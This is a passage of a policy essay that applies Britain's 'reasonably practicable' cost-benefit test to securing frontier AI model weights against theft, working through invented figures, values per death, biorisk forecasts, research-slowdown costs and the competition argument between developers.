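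Companies' revisions of their own policies give some reason to worry. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025 the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic 2026). Eight days later it announced that it had applied ASL-3 protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called the amendment minor and may have been clarifying what it had always meant, but the timing suggests that it changed the standard to one it could meet.

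Anthropic then made a larger change to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the 2025 version, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". In the 2026 version, it promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Two members of staff, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic has thus moved from something like a fixed limit to something like its own weighing of benefits against risks.

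Anthropic defends this with a serious argument: if it stopped to improve its safeguards while less careful rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe. It also concedes that it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate, though it currently judges its own.

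The law still leaves developers a good deal of discretion. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe publicly how they secure unreleased weights. An Illinois act goes further and, from 1 January 2027, will require large developers to adopt safeguards against the theft of weights, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

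Fixed requirements don't remove the problem if the developer also decides when they apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that capability was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". A company could avoid an expensive security level by judging that its model falls just short of the threshold, which is no harder than adjusting a cost-benefit analysis.

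An outside body would therefore have to set and check the trigger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards for each, much as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would work inside the companies and test whether the safeguards matched the danger. The proposal has no rule for how much a safeguard may cost.

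### Where ALARP also puts cost aside

The British method also includes a fixed requirement. In HSE's unacceptable region, the dutyholder must reduce the risk or stop the activity, almost regardless of cost. If weight theft belonged in that region, the two approaches would lead to largely the same result.

HSE's limits lead to conflicting conclusions about whether the risk from model theft is tolerable. One limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death for a member of the public. If the invented developer's 10% chance of theft threatened everyone in Britain equally, a theft would have to kill about 69,000 people on average for the risk to each person to reach that limit. By that measure, even a very dangerous model could be in the tolerable region.

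HSE's much stricter criterion for major industrial sites limits the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people to 1 in 5,000 a year. At a 10% yearly chance of theft, the developer would exceed that limit if each theft had more than a 1 in 500 chance of leading to such a disaster. For a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, 1 in 500 seems plausible, especially if the thief were a criminal group willing to sell copies. The chance could be far lower if the model lacked such abilities or the thief kept its copy secret.

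HSE doubted that this criterion would suit other kinds of hazard, so applying it to AI should require a fresh decision. However, California's legislators arrived at a similar scale of harm in Senate Bill 53, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of damage, in a single incident. They used the figure to define which risks a developer must report on and did not set a maximum frequency.

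A developer has too much at stake to decide what risk the public must accept, and its security team has no authority to do so. HSE's criterion comes from Canvey Island, where ministers judged what risk was tolerable. For model weights, the decision would fall to a legislature, or to a minister or regulator acting under its authority. Intelligence agencies would advise on who might steal a model, and scientists on what the thief could do with it. A government that wants its national industry to win may also be too lenient, but voters can at least hold it responsible.

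A decision that the risk is unacceptable would require a developer to reduce it, but would not by itself require a specific control such as an air gap or a two-person rule. Suppose a regulator concluded that each theft had a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster on that scale. The invented developer would have to cut its yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%, or remove the dangerous ability from the model. It could choose the cheapest way to do so, but it could not stop at 5%, even if going further was expensive.

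### The costs inside a fixed level

People who write fixed requirements still weigh cost, but they do it once and often don't say so. RAND's SL5 requires a completely isolated network for weights, except those in production use. Customers cannot reach a model on such a network over the internet, so without the exception a developer at SL5 could not sell online access to its models. The exception is a sensible concession to cost, but it leaves attackers a way to reach the copies that a developer uses most.

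The NRC has faced the same criticism. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that NRC staff had dropped some weapons from a draft of the design basis threat for power plants after the industry objected. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The auditors concluded that the process made the threat appear to depend on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against.

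Fixed levels can also include measures that are poor value. RAND's experts agreed more about what belonged in each level than about which measures improved security most. They argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Some called it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. RAND put hardware-enforced limits on the SL4 list, so a developer that had to meet SL4 would need them whichever group was right. If such a measure cost the invented developer $80m a year and prevented $5m of harm, it would fail the gross disproportion test even at a factor of 10.

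Measures that are poor value are hard to identify in advance, because a spare layer of defence also looks like poor value until another layer fails. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer seems to add little if the others work as intended, but it is there in case they don't. A regulator should probably let a developer drop a measure only after a test shows that the remaining defences still stop the specified attackers.

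Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared four ways of governing AI security, drawing on seven American compliance systems in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rated government-enforced standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also the most burdensome for companies. They rated voluntary collaboration lowest for security, with almost no burden. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they fit the economic argument that companies left to themselves will spend too little. Even for enforced standards, the researchers recommended matching requirements to each company's level of risk and capacity to comply.

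### Reasonable practicability against deliberate attack

Legislators have not always responded to malicious threats with fixed requirements. Britain's Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 applies to venues and events where at least 200 people may gather. The people responsible for them must have procedures for evacuating people, moving them to safety, locking the building and passing on information, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Where 800 or more may gather, they must also take reasonably practicable measures to make the premises less vulnerable. Parliament thought these duties workable even though a theatre owner knows even less about the chance of a terrorist attack than an AI developer knows about the chance of theft.

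The comparison is limited because most of the required procedures are cheap, and a theatre doesn't have to be able to defeat a foreign intelligence service to comply with the act. The act also doesn't mention gross disproportion, so a court would have to decide whether to adopt that meaning from safety law.

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers more capable attackers. Operators of assets such as power grids must have a programme to "minimise or eliminate" material risks so far as is reasonably practicable. The rules under the act cover cyber attacks and list malicious employees and contractors among the hazards. They also require operators to follow one of several listed cyber security frameworks, or an equivalent. Operators must therefore meet a baseline and reduce risks further where reasonably practicable.

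HSE's guidance for inspectors on the cyber security of industrial control systems treats an attack on a plant's controls as a possible cause of a major accident, which the dutyholder must address under the same safety law as a faulty valve. In practice, the guidance relies mainly on established technical standards rather than estimates of how often attackers will strike. These laws make it hard to argue that "reasonably practicable" has no place in security, but they support it as a legal duty combined with recognised standards. They offer little evidence that a numerical calculation works when the attacker is a state.

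### A fixed floor with weighing above it

American nuclear law combines the two approaches. In a 1987 case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires. The NRC may consider cost when it requires anything beyond that.

The same division would suit model weights. A government would define the attackers that a developer must stop for each grade of dangerous capability, and outside examiners would decide each model's grade. The developer would have to meet this minimum whatever the cost, although it could substitute one control for another if the result passed the same tests. Beyond the minimum, it would have to adopt any further control, or any set of controls that work only in combination, unless it could show that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

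A fixed floor limits the damage a self-serving estimate can do, because the developer can use its own figures only to argue about protection above the floor. The regulator can also leave disputed measures out of the floor until there is better evidence about them. Deciding where to set the floor is hard. If it is too low, the important decisions will again depend on the developer's own calculations. If it is set at SL5 for every frontier model, there is almost nothing left to weigh, and some developers would have to stop work on models that pose little danger.

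For the most dangerous models, the floor would have to be high enough to bring the risk out of the unacceptable region. Perhaps no developer can yet meet such a floor, since Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for some of these capabilities and the December 2026 reporting put both leading companies at or below SL3. Under a fixed requirement, a developer that could not meet the floor would have to leave the dangerous capability out of its model or postpone the model.

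## Putting a money value on the harm from stolen weights

A regulator can set a fixed floor for security without estimating the harm a theft would do to the public. Above that floor, a developer may refuse a control only if it costs too much for the harm it prevents, so someone has to estimate that harm in money. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders, whose losses are much harder to estimate than the developer's.

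Stolen weights could cause four main kinds of harm, and HSE's method suits only one of them well.

| Harm | Can HSE's method price it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own loss | Partly, as a saving that reduces the cost of the control | Much of it may be lost reputation and market share |
| Misuse that kills or injures people | Yes | Nobody knows how likely it is |
| Economic damage from cyberattacks | Mostly not, but other official methods can | Working out which attacks depended on the stolen model |
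| Strategic advantage to a rival state | No | There is no agreed unit |

HSE lets a company offset avoided damage against the cost of a precaution, but it does not require the company to consider its reputation, share price or market share. On a strict reading, the hypothetical developer could leave out much of its own $2bn loss. This would make little difference at a high disproportion factor, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. If part of the $2bn is compensation to victims, the analyst should leave that part out of the outsiders' losses to avoid counting it twice.

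Besides deaths and injuries, HSE's method counts ill health, evacuation, decontamination and the work of the emergency services. All of these would apply to an epidemic started with a stolen model's help. The method suits cyberattacks less well. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, it covers the death, but it has no entry for money stolen from a bank's customers. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, fills some of this gap by referring analysts to Home Office estimates of what different crimes cost society.

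The manual gives no price for strategic advantage. It accepts that the contribution of defence "cannot easily be measured in monetary terms", so officials usually set a goal and compare the cost of different ways to reach it. Whether there is a net loss at all also depends on whose welfare is counted. A government counts a rival's gain as a loss to its own country, while someone counting the whole world's welfare would treat part of it as a transfer.

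A decision-maker can still weigh a harm without pricing it by using a *switching value*, the figure at which the decision would change. Suppose a control costs $1bn a year and halves the invented developer's 10% chance of theft. Preventing harms other than strategic damage is worth $600m a year to the developer and outsiders combined, so under a plain balance the control falls $400m short. It would pass if the strategic damage from each theft were worth at least $8bn. A minister may be able to judge whether a rival having the model would be worse than losing $8bn, without having to say how much worse.

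The alternative to valuing an uncertain harm is to leave it out, which in practice gives it a value of zero. American economists are having this argument about air pollution. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises the agency for no longer putting a money value on the benefits of its rules, and replies that regulatory analysis has always had to deal with uncertainty.

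### The value of preventing a fatality

*The Green Book 2026* describes the value of preventing a fatality, which American agencies call the value of a statistical life, as the value of a small change in risk, averaged over the population. It is not the value of a person's life, and the book says that it is not for emergencies or rescues. A government can therefore use this value to choose between two road designs and spend far more to rescue a trapped miner without being inconsistent.

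HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives the current British figure for a fatal injury as £2,264,000 at 2025 prices. About £1.69m of this is for the loss of life, and the remaining £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output and health care. Employers bear only £111,200 of the total, or about 5%. The £1,336,800 in HSE's cost-benefit checklist dates from 2003, and an analyst who copied it today would undervalue deaths by about 40%. Road planners use a figure similar to HSE's current one. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* puts each road death in Great Britain at about £2.41m, which is at 2023 prices despite the title.

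American figures are much higher. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2m for 2025. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's value for 2026 as $14.1m, with a low estimate of $6.6m and a high one of $21.5m. The department reviewed studies of what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, took the middle of the range, and adjusted it for inflation and rising incomes.

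At an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, the American figures are almost five times the British one. Americans are richer than Britons, but not five times as rich, so most of the gap must come from differences in method. American agencies also disagree among themselves. In February 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew its 2024 guidance on valuing lives. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited academic critics of the draft, which had proposed doubling the value for children.

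### Building the invented $10bn

The outsiders' loss in the running example comes from a single scenario, in which a thief or the thief's customers use the model to start an epidemic:

**0.1% chance × 1,000,000 extra deaths × $10m per death = $10bn**

Each theft therefore causes an expected 1,000 deaths. All three inputs are invented. The $10m is a round number between the British and American values, and the calculation leaves out injuries, cyberattacks and strategic advantage.

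Only the value per death changes in the next table. The last column shows the most the developer might have to spend each year on a control that halves its 10% chance of theft, if the factor of 10 applies only to the benefit to outsiders.

| Value per death | Outsiders' loss from a theft | Yearly spending limit at a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, £2.264m (about $2.9m) | $2.9bn | $1.6bn |
| US health department, low ($6.6m) | $6.6bn | $3.4bn |
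| Invented round number ($10m) | $10bn | $5.1bn |
| US health department, central ($14.1m) | $14.1bn | $7.2bn |
| US health department, high ($21.5m) | $21.5bn | $10.9bn |

Using the official British value per death lowers the limit by more than two-thirds, to about what a $10m value and a disproportion factor of 3 would give. An argument about the disproportion factor is therefore incomplete until both sides agree on a value per death.

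Deciding whose deaths to count can matter even more. British appraisal covers the costs and benefits to UK society, and fewer than 1 in 100 of the world's people live in Britain. If the million deaths fell evenly across the world, about 8,400 of them would be in Britain. A theft would then cause about eight expected British deaths, valued at £19m. HSE seldom faces this problem because the people at risk from a chemical plant mostly live near it. A worldwide count seems fairer for a hazard that crosses borders, since foreigners would bear the risk without any say in it. But a national regulator might not have the legal power to adopt one.

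The US health department assumes that the value of reducing risk rises in proportion to income. In a worldwide count of harm, that rule would value a death in a poor country at a small fraction of a death in a rich one. The invented calculation avoids this problem by using $10m for every death, wherever it occurs.

### Where a probability could come from

The 0.1% figure is the weakest input. No known epidemic has come from a stolen AI model, so analysts have to rely on expert opinion instead of accident records.

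The largest survey of that opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain abilities.

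The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. The median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments required frontier models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and required companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

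Most of the survey's participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecast for 2028 should now be 1.5%. Some of them might answer differently today, though. Experts who thought AI was years away from passing the test probably imagined that a much more capable AI would pass it, and they might now trust the test less.

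Expert forecasts can show what informed people believe, how far they disagree and which conditions change their minds. Because disasters this rare give forecasters almost no feedback, the forecasts cannot establish that those beliefs are correct. The median forecast can also understate expected harm, which depends on the average. If nine experts put a risk at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 10%, the median is 0.1% but the average is about 1.1%.

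*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts capability test results into a money value, using historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. It supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100bn in harm.

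The publisher's summary of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives different figures, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, about 10,000 deaths and a cost of $120bn. The cost is higher despite fewer deaths because each death is valued at about $12m instead of about $8m. Both versions imply epidemics that kill between one and two million people, so the invented figure of one million deaths is not extreme. Reviewers reached similar median forecasts, all with high uncertainty.

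*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) is more sceptical about the whole field. It found existing studies to be at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in method and transparency. The review came out before o3's result, which weakens it somewhat, but a high score on a written test falls well short of showing that a novice could make a virus in a laboratory.

Epidemics may not be the largest risk. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the 89 proven forecasters and 80 experts in the institute's 2022 tournament rated biological threats a less likely cause of catastrophe than either AI or nuclear weapons. The $10bn could therefore be too low because it omits other disasters, though it could also be too high, since the 0.1% is a guess.

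### Only the harm that theft adds

The two studies of AI and epidemics considered what might happen if the world's AI models had dangerous abilities, and did not examine theft. The value of guarding weights depends on how much harm a theft would add. If an attacker could have done the same damage with a model that was already public, preventing the theft would not have reduced the harm.

The main public alternatives to a stolen model are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If that gap stays the same, a stolen frontier model loses most of its advantage over them within about four months.

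This gives some reason to doubt the invented 0.1%. To add that much risk during the four months the advantage lasts, the theft would have to raise the yearly chance of a million-death epidemic by 0.3 percentage points. That is a quarter of the 1.2-point rise that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts associated with AI matching the virologists, which covered epidemics with as few as 100,000 deaths. A figure that high seems implausible if an intelligence agency steals the model and keeps it secret, but it is easier to defend if a criminal group puts the weights online. At $100bn a year, four months of general access would cost about $33bn, so a 30% chance that the thief released the weights would be enough for an expected loss of $10bn.

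The lag argument fails in several cases. The lag refers to general ability, and it may be much longer for the abilities that matter most, for instance if open-weight developers remove dangerous biology from their training data. Four months can also be long enough to do permanent damage. An epidemic started with the stolen model's help could continue after a similar model became public, and a state could use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research and keep some of the lead afterwards. In cybersecurity, defenders need those months to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools.

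The lag may also depend on theft. If developers of open-weight models learn from stolen ones, better security at the leading companies would lengthen it. A thief who steals weights every year gains a new advantage each time, so the invented example uses a yearly chance of theft.

Each developer could argue that its own weights add little danger because another company will soon release or lose something similar. If every developer relied on this argument, none would protect its weights, and the argument would become true. A regulator should therefore be reluctant to lower its estimate of the harm from one theft because of other leaks that it could also prevent.

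### Valuing a risk to everyone

Economists have applied the same value of preventing a fatality to much larger dangers. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a person who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, or $10m per expected death. That payment is more than a year's economic output per person, but if the danger is spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year. Spending about 5% of GDP annually could then be justified if the money reduced the risk effectively.

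Jones also built a formal model, in which spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he tried, even though he gave no value to future generations. For an economy of $30 trillion, roughly the size of America's, 1% is $300bn a year. But he told Gilson (2026), who profiled the work for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

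One of Jones's two routes to catastrophe resembles the theft scenario. In it, a malicious person uses AI to design an extremely lethal virus that takes three weeks to cause symptoms. But his budget covers the whole danger from AI, and he considers a 1% chance of death for everyone. The invented developer's weak security adds only about 100 expected deaths a year worldwide, which is a 1 in 80 million annual chance of death for each person. Jones's work is a reason to take the benefit side seriously, but it cannot show that any particular company should isolate its computers.

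In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify governments spending far more on catastrophic risks than they do now. Longtermists, who give great weight to the people who might live in the distant future, often argue that human extinction would prevent so many future lives that almost any reduction in its probability is worth having. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would require the present generation to accept extreme sacrifices, and that a democratic government could not act on it. They propose that governments count the benefits to people alive now, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future generations.

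### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Counting only living people removes the worst version of the problem, but a milder version remains. Suppose someone claims that each theft has a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive. That adds 8,200 expected deaths, worth $82bn at $10m each, which is about eight times the invented $10bn. At 1 in a billion, it adds only $82m. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities, so an analyst could justify or dismiss almost any control by choosing between them.

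The objection applies more to numbers that lack evidence than to small numbers. The hypothetical epidemic, at 1 in 10,000 a year, is ten times as likely as the explosion at HSE's hypothetical chemical plant, but the evidence for each step from the theft to the deaths is much weaker.

A reasonable rule would be to include a scenario in the calculation only if someone can describe each step from the theft to the harm, and if there is some evidence about each one from tests, history or forecasts. Other scenarios may still be important, but they belong in the political decision about the fixed floor, where a legislature can take responsibility for acting on a possibility that nobody can quantify.

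Many decisions do not need a precise estimate of harm, only a switching value, which is the level of harm at which the decision changes. The two-person rule in the earlier example costs the developer $10m a year more than it saves and reduces the yearly chance of theft by 2 percentage points, so a plain balance requires it whenever outsiders would lose more than $500m from a theft. A $500m loss is equivalent to 50 expected deaths at $10m each, or a 1 in 20,000 chance of the million-death epidemic. The $10bn estimate could be almost 20 times too high and the developer would still have to adopt the rule.

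### Counting the fear of disaster twice

An analyst can account for the public's particular aversion to large disasters by raising the value of preventing each death, much as HSE doubles it for cancer. A regulator can instead raise the disproportion factor, which HSE already expects to be higher where an accident would have severe consequences, but doing both would count the same aversion twice.

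Suppose an analyst doubles the value per death to $20m because the deaths would come from a catastrophe, and then applies a factor of 10 for the same reason. Doubling the value raises the most the developer might have to spend to halve its chance of theft from $5.1bn to $10.1bn a year, the same as using a factor of 20 with the original value. If the analyst also triples the probability to be cautious, the limit reaches $30.1bn, equivalent to a factor of 60, although the analyst's stated factor is still 10.

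The calculation would be clearer if it used an ordinary value per death and an unbiased average for the probability, and accounted for aversion to disasters only in the disproportion factor. A regulator that prefers a higher value for catastrophic deaths should lower the factor to compensate.

Official values can also lead to double counting in a less obvious way. HSE's £2.264m already includes lost output and health care, so an analyst who adds hospital bills for the people who died, or the work they would have done, counts those losses twice. It does not include the cost of schools and businesses closing during an epidemic, so the analyst should add that.

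## Which costs count, and who bears them

The developer must also estimate what a control would cost, and HSE limits what the estimate can include. The courts describe this cost, or "sacrifice", as "money, time or trouble". HSE accepts the expense of installing, running and maintaining a measure, and of training people to use it. It also accepts productivity lost as a direct result of the measure, such as when a new guard makes a machine less efficient.

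The costs must be necessary for the measure ("no gold plating"). A developer that refurbishes its offices while isolating a cluster cannot count the refurbishment as a security cost. Only costs that the dutyholder itself bears count. If an air gap delayed a model that would have helped find a new drug, HSE's calculation would leave out the loss to patients. That loss might count under Fingleton's proposal to consider whether a measure prevents a desirable activity.

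HSE subtracts savings from the cost, so a control that costs the invented developer $300m a year and saves it $100m in expected theft losses has a net cost of $200m. The disproportion factor in the running example therefore multiplies only the benefit to outsiders.

HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford a measure, or whether the measure would make a project unprofitable, because it "must present duty-holders with a level playing field". Under the same rule, a start-up and a large company with equally dangerous models would have to meet the same standard. This is hard on the start-up, but taking ability to pay into account would let a company put the public at more risk because it was short of money. A small developer could still refuse a control if its model was less dangerous, since the control would then prevent less harm.

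In one narrow exception, HSE accepts that it could not reject a design if "the very essence or ethos of the business" depended on it, though the dutyholder would still have to reduce the risks of that design. Selling online access to a model might qualify, because customers can't reach a fully isolated model, but letting every researcher copy the weights almost certainly would not qualify.

### Lost sales and postponed sales

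HSE distinguishes lost production from postponed production. If an oil platform stops while workers fit a safety device, the oil is still in the field afterwards. The operator can count the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil. Companies can count lost production in full only if they can't make it up later.

For an AI developer, this distinction could change the cost more than tenfold. Suppose a control delays the invented developer's next model by two months, and the model would earn $300m a month for a year. If the model still sells for a full year, the developer loses only interest, about $36m at 6% a year. If a rival's better model will end those sales on the same date whether or not the launch is delayed, the developer loses two months of income, or $600m.

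The larger figure is probably closer to the truth for a developer acting alone, because releasing a model later doesn't change when it goes out of date. But if the same control also delayed the rival, sales would end later too, and much of the income counted as lost would only be delayed.

HSE expects a dutyholder that counts lost production as a cost to show that better scheduling would not reduce the loss. An AI developer, for instance, would have to explain why it couldn't take its cluster offline between training runs. HSE allows the dutyholder to count a permanent slowdown that scheduling can't reduce, such as researchers waiting every day for a second person's approval.

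### How much strict security slows research

Invoices show how much equipment and guards cost. Slower research is likely to be the largest cost of strict security and the hardest to check, because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without the security measures.

*Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a staff member at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how security controls would slow researchers down. They would wait for permission to run experiments or use new tools, and for someone to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. They might be unable to export large amounts of data from an experiment, in case it revealed too much about the weights. They would also have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. The writer expects research to slow "a lot" but gives no percentage, and considers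 this a minimal burden for companies whose technology might cause extreme harm.

There seems to be no published measurement of how much security controls slow AI development. *Lock down the labs*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, uses a figure of 10% to illustrate an argument but gives no basis for it. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, says slower development is the main reason that SL5, the strictest security level, would be very costly, but its author was passing on impressions from conversations with security specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for data-centre standards that are "productivity-optimised", so even people designing that level treat lost productivity as a problem to solve.

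Brianna Rosen's remarks in December 2026 support the same conclusion. English-language accounts, such as Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, report only her saying that isolation and access limits could slow development. A Chinese-language account in World Journal, *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, reports a stronger claim, that companies would become less competitive, work more slowly and bear a real economic cost. She gave no figure either.

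The missing figure for research slowdown can decide whether a control is required. If the invented developer spends $5bn a year on research, a 10% slowdown wastes about $500m. A control that caused this slowdown, had no other costs and halved the 10% chance of theft would pass a plain balance, where the limit is $600m. If the slowdown were 15%, the control would waste $750m and fail. A disproportion factor of 3 would raise the limit to $1.8bn, so the developer would have to accept a slowdown of up to 36%. With a factor of 10, the limit would exceed its entire research budget.

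A developer might object that good research is worth more than it costs. It could measure the delay by lost sales instead of research costs, but adding the two would count much of the delay twice.

Developers and governments could collect better evidence. Approval software records how long each request waits, and a developer could put one team under a new control for three months and compare its output with another's. Both methods are imperfect. Waiting times, for example, overstate the loss because researchers do other work while they wait, but the records also miss experiments that nobody bothers to propose. The American think tank IFP recommends that US government bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and prototype them in a government facility. If researchers did real work there, a regulator would have an estimate that didn't come from a company trying to avoid the control.

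### The argument from competition

A developer that slows down alone also falls behind its rivals. If those rivals are less careful, it can argue that the public is worse off too. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it defended its February 2026 policy revision, saying that less careful rivals would set the pace if it stopped. On this view, the cost of a control includes lost influence over safety, because a company that falls behind has less say in how the rest of the industry behaves.

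Anthropic used this argument to defend its decision not to promise a halt, and the argument is weaker for a control that delays work by a few weeks. It also fits poorly with HSE's method, because harm to the public from a rival's carelessness is not a cost to the dutyholder. The closest category is transferred risk, as when a factory fan removes fumes from the workshop and blows them at the neighbours. HSE subtracts the neighbours' added risk from the benefit of the fan. However, its inspectors consider a transferred risk only as far as the dutyholder controls it, and Anthropic does not control its rivals.

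If a regulator did count lost influence, it would have to decide whether to treat it as an extra cost or as a reduction in the control's benefit. Suppose the lost influence is worth $200m a year to outsiders, and the control again halves the chance of theft. With a disproportion factor of 10, counting the loss as an extra cost lowers the developer's spending limit from $5.1bn to $4.9bn. Subtracting it from the benefit lowers the limit to $3.1bn, because the loss is then multiplied by 10.

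Counting a strategic loss as a cost has an official precedent. The UK Ministry of Defence's training presentation *Journey to ALARP* includes "loss of defence capability" as well as money in the cost of reducing a risk. But the ministry is responsible for the country's defence. A private developer that counted the loss of its lead in the same way would be deciding for itself that its lead was in the national interest.

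The strongest objection to the competition argument is that every developer can use it. If five developers each refuse a control because the other four lack it, all five remain exposed, even though each has described its own position accurately. Earlier policies from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, quoted by AI Lab Watch, show how easily this could happen. DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection, but promised to stay more protective than that rival. OpenAI's condition is better, but it permits a low standard if the rival is careless enough.

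A rule that binds every developer removes most of the competitive cost. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls the problem a tragedy of the commons because a 10% slowdown may hurt one company acting alone, but no company falls behind the others if all accept it. The rule would need outside inspectors, because a company cannot easily prove to its rivals how secure it is, and each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners.

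### What a national rule leaves

A national rule would not bind developers in other countries. US companies and policymakers fear that China would take the lead in AI if the US slowed down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink their lead over Chinese companies but probably not eliminate it. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The article estimates that they would trail by 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods, mainly because the leading US companies have roughly 16 times more computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Copying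 American models closes about half of that gap, leaving roughly the one seen today. If American developers slowed, Chinese ones would have less to copy. The evidence on copying is scarce, and the article did not examine security controls, which also make theft harder.

Even so, a large slowdown can lose more of the lead than it protects. Aschenbrenner's choice is easy because he compares keeping 90% of America's speed with having "everything instantly stolen", but the invented developer faces a 10% yearly chance of theft. If a theft would wipe out a seven-month lead, a control that halves that chance saves about a third of a month each year on average, while the 10% slowdown it causes loses 1.2 months. Measured only by the lead, the control is worthwhile if the yearly chance of theft is above about 34%, assuming that foreign rivals do not slow down as well. At 10%, it is justified only if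 theft would do enough other harm.

### When people want slower progress

Slower research has counted as a cost so far, but some of the researchers would welcome it. In July 2026 Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His colleague Alex Zhao warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as Axios reported.

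According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written a second part to his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, setting out what legislation should include. OpenAI suggested tracking how well its base models predict text as one way to judge the pace. Amodei's position is compatible with the competition argument, since a company can want everyone to slow down and still fear doing so alone.

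HSE would count the research delay as a cost whether it harmed or benefited society. A chemical company can include lost output even if its neighbours would prefer the plant to close. A plain balance of costs and benefits to society could count the delay as either a cost or a benefit, and that choice can decide the result. In the table, a control costs the hypothetical developer $200m a year in equipment and staff, halves the chance of theft and delays research, a loss the developer values at $500m.

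| How the delay counts | Total cost | Total benefit | Plain balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a loss of $500m | $700m | $600m | Developer may refuse |
| As neither loss nor gain | $200m | $600m | Developer must adopt |
| As a gain of $500m | $200m | $1,100m | Developer must adopt |

*All figures are invented.*

At a factor of 3, the cost limit would be $1.6bn, so the developer would have to adopt the control even if the delay counted as a loss. If the delay were valued at $1.5bn, the developer would no longer have to adopt it.

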